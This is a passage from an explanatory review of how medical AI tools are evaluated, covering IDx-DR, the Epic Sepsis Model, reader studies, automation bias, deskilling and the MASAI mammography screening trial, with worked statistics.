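Both results exceeded the targets IDx had agreed with the FDA in advance, but the formal statistical test was against the lower pass marks in the other column. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial is strong evidence that the true figure is above 75% and weaker evidence that it is above 85%. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale.

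The software flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease. Most of the 25 it missed had milder forms, and it flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form, in which abnormal new vessels grow. Another 73 people completed the trial but are not counted in these figures. The reading centre had no grade for 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the level that the trial had to rule out. The software gave no result for the other 33, of whom 10 had the disease. Clinics are supposed to retest or refer patients without a result, so the software had not given these 10 a false all-clear.

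An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, about ten points higher. This was partly because the laboratory's experts had graded the same photographs that the software analysed, so, as in the dental studies, disease that the images did not show could not count as missed. The laboratory images were probably also better than those taken by newly trained clinic staff. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems, reports that the sensitivity of IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore) in a Dutch study also depended on the grading standard, ranging from 79% to 91%.

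Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. This is reassuring, but the subgroup estimates were imprecise because only 198 participants had the disease. For a subgroup of 50 of them, the margin of error would have been about 9 percentage points either way.

The FDA's decision summary, copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, also reports a repeatability test. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each on two cameras. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them and changed its answer once for the other. The summary also gives a positive predictive value of 73% for the enriched sample. Among the 500 analysed participants whom the clinics recruited without enrichment, 97 had the disease. At that prevalence, the positive predictive value would be about 69%.

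The FDA then wrote several of these elements into its requirements for later devices of the same type. Makers must measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, provide a training programme and test whether the training works. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later autonomous system, AEYE-DS, which its maker tested in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in total.

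### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from their record about every 15 minutes. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

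Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 Michigan Medicine hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the area under the curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of patients. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

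Epic disputed the findings. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' configuration hypothetical and said they had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It considered their threshold low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

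The point about the threshold is weak. The hospital had chosen a value within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but caught no more cases, and probably fewer. The area under the curve also doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. But the model raised alerts on 6,971 hospital stays to find them, or about 38 stays for each patient.

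The two sides also used different reference standards. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code shows that someone recorded sepsis at some point, but it is a poor guide to when the illness began, and an early-warning tool needs that timing.

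Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its area under the curve in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

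#### Inputs that leak the answer

Some of the apparent accuracy comes from predictions made after a doctor already suspects sepsis. The doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, and both actions enter the record. A model that uses the record can then give the patient a high score, but the score only reflects the doctor's suspicion. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

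University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the tool's accuracy on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The area under the curve was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The model was hardly better than chance in that last period, when a warning could still have given doctors new information.

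#### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of algorithm that each health system can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 patient encounters at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), the new version's area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90, so leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than before.

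False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the new version does not score patients reliably in that hour if they have no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

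Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at nine Massachusetts hospitals, so that its scores could not influence care. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis and got areas under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They also checked for leakage and concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is true for scores before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but for scores before the first lactate test, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 on the definition Epic used for training. Some of the fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis, because another performance measure rose at the same time.

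The second version seems to be a real improvement on the first, but many hospitals have yet to benefit from it. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 still had the first.

### Unrepresentative cases, shortcuts and late thresholds

A test can also mislead because its cases are too easy. About 68% of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients were not very ill, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. A hospital that wants to use the model on admitted patients should base its plans on the lower figure.

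Shortcut learning is harder to spot. It happens when software bases its answers on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 mammograms with cancer and 1,000 normal ones. A cancer hospital supplies 900 of the cancer mammograms and 100 of the normal ones, and a screening centre supplies the rest. Each site's X-ray machine prints its own small mark in the corner of the image. Software that learned only to recognise the cancer hospital's mark would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on these images.

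Splitting these images at random into training and test sets would not expose the problem, because both sets would contain the same pattern. The software would fail at a clinic with only one machine, where it would flag either every woman or none. A tester could catch this earlier by calculating accuracy separately for each machine, or by collecting cancer cases and normal exams from the same sites in similar proportions. Cropping out the marks also helps, but machines differ in contrast and sharpness too, and software can detect those differences even when a person can't.

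Software design can reduce the risk. IDx-DR has separate detectors for haemorrhages and other known signs of retinopathy, and a second stage combines their outputs into a result. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design makes the system more robust and less prone to racial bias, because the signs are the same in all groups. The argument is plausible, although the results from ten clinics are better evidence than the design. The FDA authorised the system for only one camera model. This removes one source of variation, but the trial provides no evidence about other cameras.

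The last problem is choosing the threshold after seeing the results. A tester can get a sensitivity of 90% from any software that produces a score by lowering the threshold until 90% of the diseased cases are above it. Because the tester chose that sensitivity, only the specificity at that threshold is a finding. If the tester instead tries many thresholds and publishes the one with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity, some of its advantage will be luck, especially in a small sample. The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure accuracy on another.

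Wong and colleagues set their thresholds from the test data so that they could compare the four health systems at the same sensitivity. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. A hospital therefore needs results from its own patients to choose a threshold, and it has to recheck them later because performance can drift.

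### What researchers should report

Readers can detect these problems only if researchers disclose enough about the test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets the current standard for what such studies should report. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process that produced it. It builds on STARD 2015, the general standard for diagnostic tests, with 18 new or modified items.

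The items closely follow the steps of a good test. Researchers should state the intended use, the software version and the expertise users need. They should explain where the cases came from, who labelled them, why they chose the reference standard and how they set the sample size. They have to distinguish thresholds set in advance from exploratory ones, and explain how they handled missing or inconclusive results. They should also describe how the test set differs from the training data, and whether its distribution of disease matches that of the intended population. The results should include the full table of software outputs against the reference standard, with confidence intervals, and any analysis of errors and bias.

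TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is the corresponding standard for prediction models such as Epic's, and both of the 2026 sepsis studies followed it. It covers how researchers developed and tested a model, including the choice of inputs, the definition of the outcome and the handling of missing data. Researchers following it should also report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop the condition. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends using both kinds of standard for a new screening test, together with PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging how likely a prediction study's design is to bias its results.

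STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI set no minimum accuracy or sample size. A researcher could comply fully after testing a tool on 50 patients from one hospital and choosing the threshold afterwards, though readers would at least know to discount the result. Compliance also varies. One research team completed *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* with page references for most items but left blank the entries for the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, access to the study protocol, and commercial interests.

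## Testing whether the supervising expert catches errors

Expert review is a safeguard, and researchers can measure how well it works by counting how many of the software's errors the supervising expert catches. A standalone test measures only the software's errors.

### What the catch rate is worth

Suppose a tool gives a wrong result in 5% of cases and an expert reviews every result. Suppose also that an alert expert catches 80% of the errors, while one who has come to trust the tool catches 40%. If N is the number of cases, e the tool's error rate and c the expert's catch rate, the number of errors that remain after review is N × e × (1 − c).

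| Tool's error rate | Share the expert catches | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 25 | 15 |

In the last row, the maker has halved the tool's error rate. If the expert trusts the better tool and checks it less carefully, more errors get through than when an alert expert checks the worse tool. The error rate would have to fall to about 1.7% for the trusting expert to miss only 10 errors.

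The formula leaves out the errors that experts introduce. An expert who wrongly overrules 1% of the 950 correct results adds 9 or 10 new errors, which nearly doubles the total in the first row. The catch rate is an average, and it is probably lowest on difficult cases, where the tool is also most likely to be wrong.

### Reader studies

Researchers usually measure an expert's performance with a tool in a reader study. In a typical one, *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), twelve radiologists read 314 mammograms in two sessions, one with AI support and one without. For each breast, they marked the most suspicious lesion, if there was one, and graded it on BI-RADS, radiologists' standard scale of suspicion. The sessions were four weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the cases. The study had a crossover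 design, in which some readers start with the software and others without it, so that practice does not favour either condition.

Because the same twelve radiologists read the same mammograms with and without the software, differences in skill between them largely cancel out. Twelve other radiologists might have gained more or less from the software, so the statistical analysis still has to allow for chance in the choice of readers as well as cases.

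In another design, the radiologist records a judgement, looks at the software's marks and records a second judgement, all in a single session. This is cheaper, but a radiologist who knows that help is coming may search less carefully the first time, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

Both designs measure how a tool changes experts' judgements in an experiment, which can differ from ordinary work in, for example, the share of cases that are cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to examine how a high share of cancers affects radiologists. Half the mammograms in their set showed cancer, whereas in screening the share is closer to 1 in 200. A radiologist who finds cancer in every other exam has good reason to search hard and take each mark seriously. The radiologists also did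 all the readings without AI first and the readings with AI at least six weeks later, so any other change in how they read during that time could have affected the comparison.

A reader study doesn't affect any patient's care, and its sessions are too short to show how experts behave after a year with the tool. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that experts can use the tool well than that they will do so in routine practice.

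### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American radiology learned this from computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998, and the early evidence was favourable. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a 2000 study in which radiologists missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. That estimate holds only if radiologists act on every correct mark.

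Real readers gained less. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had appeared after a negative screening result. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. In a screening population where 0.5% of women have cancer, these changes would mean about 140 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

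The FDA tried to keep radiologists' judgment independent of the software. Radiologists had to read the mammogram before they saw the software's marks, and they were not supposed to drop a finding of their own because the software had not marked it. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD. Radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of those for Medicare patients.

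Large studies of routine practice came later. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, links mammography records to cancer registries to show which women developed cancer within a year of screening. In 2007, researchers published an analysis of 43 centres, seven of which had adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls for each additional cancer found. This is close to the 140 from the reader study, but partly by luck, because that study used unusually difficult cancers.

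A later, larger analysis covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. According to NEJM Clinician, sensitivity did not change after centres adopted CAD, and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. This drop was smaller than the one in the first study.

By 2015 researchers could compare 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
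| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the software does not explain it. The last row suggests that CAD made some radiologists worse, but this is much less certain than the absence of any overall benefit, because the mammograms were not assigned at random and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult exams. The researchers advised caution about that comparison. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, the family physician Joshua Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare payment for CAD and argued that broad investment in new medical technologies should wait for large studies of their effect in practice.

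Researchers have proposed several reasons for the failure, including the number of false marks. Even if CAD helped radiologists find one more cancer among every 1,000 women, the most optimistic estimate, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. In one early study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of all marks, and anyone who rejects that many will sometimes reject a correct one.

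The software also did harm when it left lesions unmarked. In an earlier reader study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion without calcium deposits abnormal if the software had not marked it. They seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance, despite the FDA's rule.

The software was also best at marking calcium deposits, which are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive breast cancer that grows slowly or not at all in some women. In the 2015 study, radiologists using CAD found this cancer more often (1.2 per 1,000, compared with 0.9 without it) but did not find invasive cancers more often.

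Today's mammography software is far more accurate than older computer-aided detection (CAD), and the MASAI trial has tested one such product in real screening. Fewer false marks should reduce the problems those marks cause. But greater accuracy could make over-reliance worse, because experts have more reason to rely on software that is usually right.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Ordinary reader studies contain only the errors that the software happens to make, which may be few. To measure automation bias more directly, researchers plant errors. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review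 of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience.

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how readers of brain artery scans respond when AI falsely marks an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI marks, and the researchers recorded how often the readers rated a scan as unremarkable when it had a false mark.

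| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It seems to have protected the best readers completely in the aneurysm study, but very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Several of the false aneurysm marks were on normal variations in artery shape, which a specialist can recognise with some confidence. Grading a mammogram is more a matter of degree, so a radiologist can more easily justify the neighbouring grade.

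The mammography figures probably overstate how much wrong suggestions mislead readers, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and right suggestions may have helped some readers do better than they would have unaided. The aneurysm study avoids this problem by comparing false marks with no marks, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would accept. This could bias the result in either direction, since frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, while a reader who sees an error once a month may have stopped looking for them.

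The two experiments are good evidence that the catch rate varies with who does the checking, though neither gives a rate that a hospital could simply adopt. If a maker tests its tool with specialists who have 20 years of experience and a hospital then gives it to trainees, the hospital can learn little from the reader study about how many errors the trainees will catch.

### Skill after months of working with AI

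An expert who relies on software for long enough may also become worse at the task itself, and would then catch a smaller share of errors even when alert. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

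Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off at random according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

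The main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors who had less time or were more tired might have found fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. They attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the records did not show.

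The detection rate with AI switched on in the second period also fits this objection. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before any doctor had used AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would do the same, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if working with AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, the unaided groups in earlier randomised trials may have done unusually badly, and those trials would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

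The doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 examinations both before and after the change, so they do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as hypothesis-generating.

A prospective trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

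| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. The trial was too small to exclude a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. But these results would be hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one. Both studies could be right if doctors mainly lose the ability to spot very small polyps, since the Norwegian trial did not count those under 5 millimetres.

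Some specialists dispute that losing unaided skill is necessarily bad. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish this loss from automation bias, which is a failure of judgement in the moment. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest, such as checking that they have inspected the whole bowel. This becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. These measures matter especially in a hospital that relies on experts to catch the software's errors, because performance with AI can look excellent while the experts' own ability declines.

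### Physicians and language models on written cases

Trials of language models usually measure how well physicians answer with the model's help, not how many of its errors they catch. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 US physicians decided how to manage five written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who followed an expert rubric gave the GPT-4 group 43.0% of the available points on average and the other group 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers, but some of their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for either time or length.

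The rubric gave points for appropriate decisions but deducted none for wrong ones. A physician who copied five of the model's suggestions, one of them dangerous, could therefore score as well as one who removed the dangerous suggestion. For this reason, the researchers also rated the potential for harm. They judged that 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 had a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% without it, and that 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively, had a medium likelihood. These results show no sign of a large effect either way, but the analysis was exploratory.

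GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. If physicians had kept the model's good suggestions and added their own knowledge, they should have scored higher than the model alone. The trial provides no evidence that physicians improved on the model's answers, though its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of several points.

The order in which physicians read a case and see the software's output might matter. Radiologists using CAD had to form their own view first, whereas physicians may consult Transpara's marks before they read the mammogram. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with a language model in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's and criticise both. One group saw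 the model's analysis first. The other group answered alone, then showed the model their answers and could revise them.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for care, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better. This doesn't settle whether doctors should think for themselves first, because the model was very good at these six cases, so physicians who followed it closely would do well. Seeing the model's answer first could do more harm on cases where it was wrong, but the trial did not use planted errors to test this.

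The physicians who answered first answered again after consulting the model, and comparing the two sets of answers gives some information about harm. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The physician's answer also influenced the model's. When the physician answered first, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer, but it did not reliably do so. A physician who hopes the model will catch a mistake may therefore get the same mistake back, with arguments in its favour. When the physician answers first, agreement between the two is thus poor evidence that either is right.

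GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer errors on these cases. That would help patients but give physicians less practice in noticing errors. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient, which is one reason for studies in clinics, such as a recent trial in Kenya.

### Checking a mark and checking an argument

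When software marks a region on a mammogram as suspicious, the radiologist knows where to look and can check that single claim against the image. Even so, the CAD studies suggest that radiologists often failed to benefit from correct marks. Cancers the software misses are harder to catch than false marks, because the radiologist has to search the rest of the image without help.

Advice from a language model may contain a dozen claims about the patient, the disease and the treatment. Some are in the patient's record or the medical literature, but others may be in neither. Sound reasoning from an invented fact can still lead to the wrong treatment. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's answer described a patient as having a fever, although the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. One physician noticed and objected, and the model's reply accepted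 the correction. That physician only had to compare the answer with a short written case. In a hospital, the temperature might be one entry among thousands, and the physician would need a reason to look it up.

Omissions are even harder to catch. A doctor can discover that a summary has left out a penicillin allergy only by already knowing about the allergy or by reading the record that the summary was supposed to replace. Checking everything can therefore use up the time that the software saves, so in practice doctors will check some claims and trust the rest.

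Fluent writing may also make people less inclined to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. In an experiment that comes close, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) read breast images with advice from a language model that was sometimes deliberately wrong. The researchers counted automation bias whenever a resident's grade or management plan matched the wrong advice, so the count can include residents who would have made the same mistake alone. The advice was also just a numerical risk and a stated interpretation, which is more like a mark on an image than a page of argument.

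In a better test of supervision, researchers would plant the errors that language models actually make, such as an invented symptom, an omitted allergy or a wrong dose, in otherwise good answers. Physicians like those who will use the product would review the answers under normal time pressure, and a comparison group would handle the same cases without the model. By the formula for sensitivity, researchers would need about 246 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points, and somewhat more if each physician reviews several. At a realistic error rate of 5%, that would take about 4,900 answers. Planting errors more densely would require far fewer answers, but an error in every third answer may make physicians much more alert than they would be at work.

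## Running a trial to show that a narrow tool helps patients

To find out whether a tool improves patients' health, researchers have to use it in real care, give a comparable group the usual care, and follow both groups long enough to compare their outcomes. Such trials are rare, and the most complete example in breast screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of Transpara whose main result was published in January 2026.

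### How the score decided who read each mammogram

In Sweden, as in Europe generally, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Radiologists are in short supply, so the investigators wanted to know whether Transpara could pick out the exams that need only one reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. Transpara version 1.7.0 scored each exam from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of exams would get each score. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious regions on exams scoring 8 or more, and radiologists turned the marks on only after reading the exam without them. Radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose exam was in the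 riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists were deliberately shown the score before they started reading, although experiments on automation bias suggest this could be a mistake. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew cancer was rare among exams with low scores, and to search harder if they knew it was common among those with high scores. The results for the first 80,000 women show that the scores did separate the exams well.

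| Score | Radiologists per exam | Exams | Cancers found | Exams per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These figures don't prove that one reader was enough for the low scores. If a single radiologist, reassured by a score of 3, overlooked a cancer, it would not be counted among the six in the first row. It would be found later, perhaps when the woman felt a lump.

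### Who took part, and why the comparison was double reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported or standard reading just after the radiographer took the images. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew the assignment. The radiologists did, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams they would read, which kept radiologists who were keen on AI from doing most of the AI-supported reading.

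The investigators excluded nobody who was eligible for screening, so the trial included women with implants and women who had already had breast cancer. The software failed to score 368 exams in the AI group. Radiologists read these exams in the usual way, but the statisticians still counted them in the AI group because a screening programme that uses the software will have such failures too.

The other group got ordinary double reading. Swedish women already have two readers, so a Swedish health authority has to decide whether to replace that arrangement. Comparing Transpara with a single radiologist would have been an easier test, since a second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite.

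### Interval cancers as the main outcome

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some grow quickly after the mammogram. In retrospective studies, about 20 to 30% of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs on the mammogram. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

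Counting the cancers found at screening would have been much quicker, but a higher count is ambiguous. It may mean that women are treated sooner, or that more women are treated for cancers that would never have caused symptoms. A fall in interval cancers is easier to interpret, because most of these are cancers that caused symptoms after a clear screening result.

Deaths from breast cancer would be an even better measure, but comparing them would require a trial with far more women and many more years. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", meaning that it can stand in for deaths. An interval cancer is also a serious illness in itself, so the interval cancer rate is closer to a patient outcome than a detection rate is. Nobody has yet shown that women screened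 with Transpara live longer.

### The non-inferiority margin

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial that mainly tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a tool whose main expected benefit is saving work, because a health service short of radiologists may accept slightly worse results in exchange if it knows how much worse they could be.

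Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with double reading, after weighing the extra cancers against the reading work saved. At the control group's rate, that would be about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 19 among the 53,000 in the AI group. Whether that would be tolerable depends on values, and another country could reasonably choose a stricter margin.

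*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. After exclusions, 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 93 of 52,872 in the control group.

- AI-supported reading: 82 / 53,043 = 1.55 per 1,000
- Double reading: 93 / 52,872 = 1.76 per 1,000
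- Ratio: 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

With so few cancers, the ratio could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. The standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × 0.151), or 0.65 to 1.18.

The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, but an increase of more than 20% is unlikely.

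The trial passed narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.21, and the trial would have failed. With about 90 interval cancers in each group, it could pass only if the AI group happened to have around 10% fewer. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that was about one in four. The investigators had planned for at least an 80% chance of passing, so they presumably expected more interval cancers or some benefit from the software.

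### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

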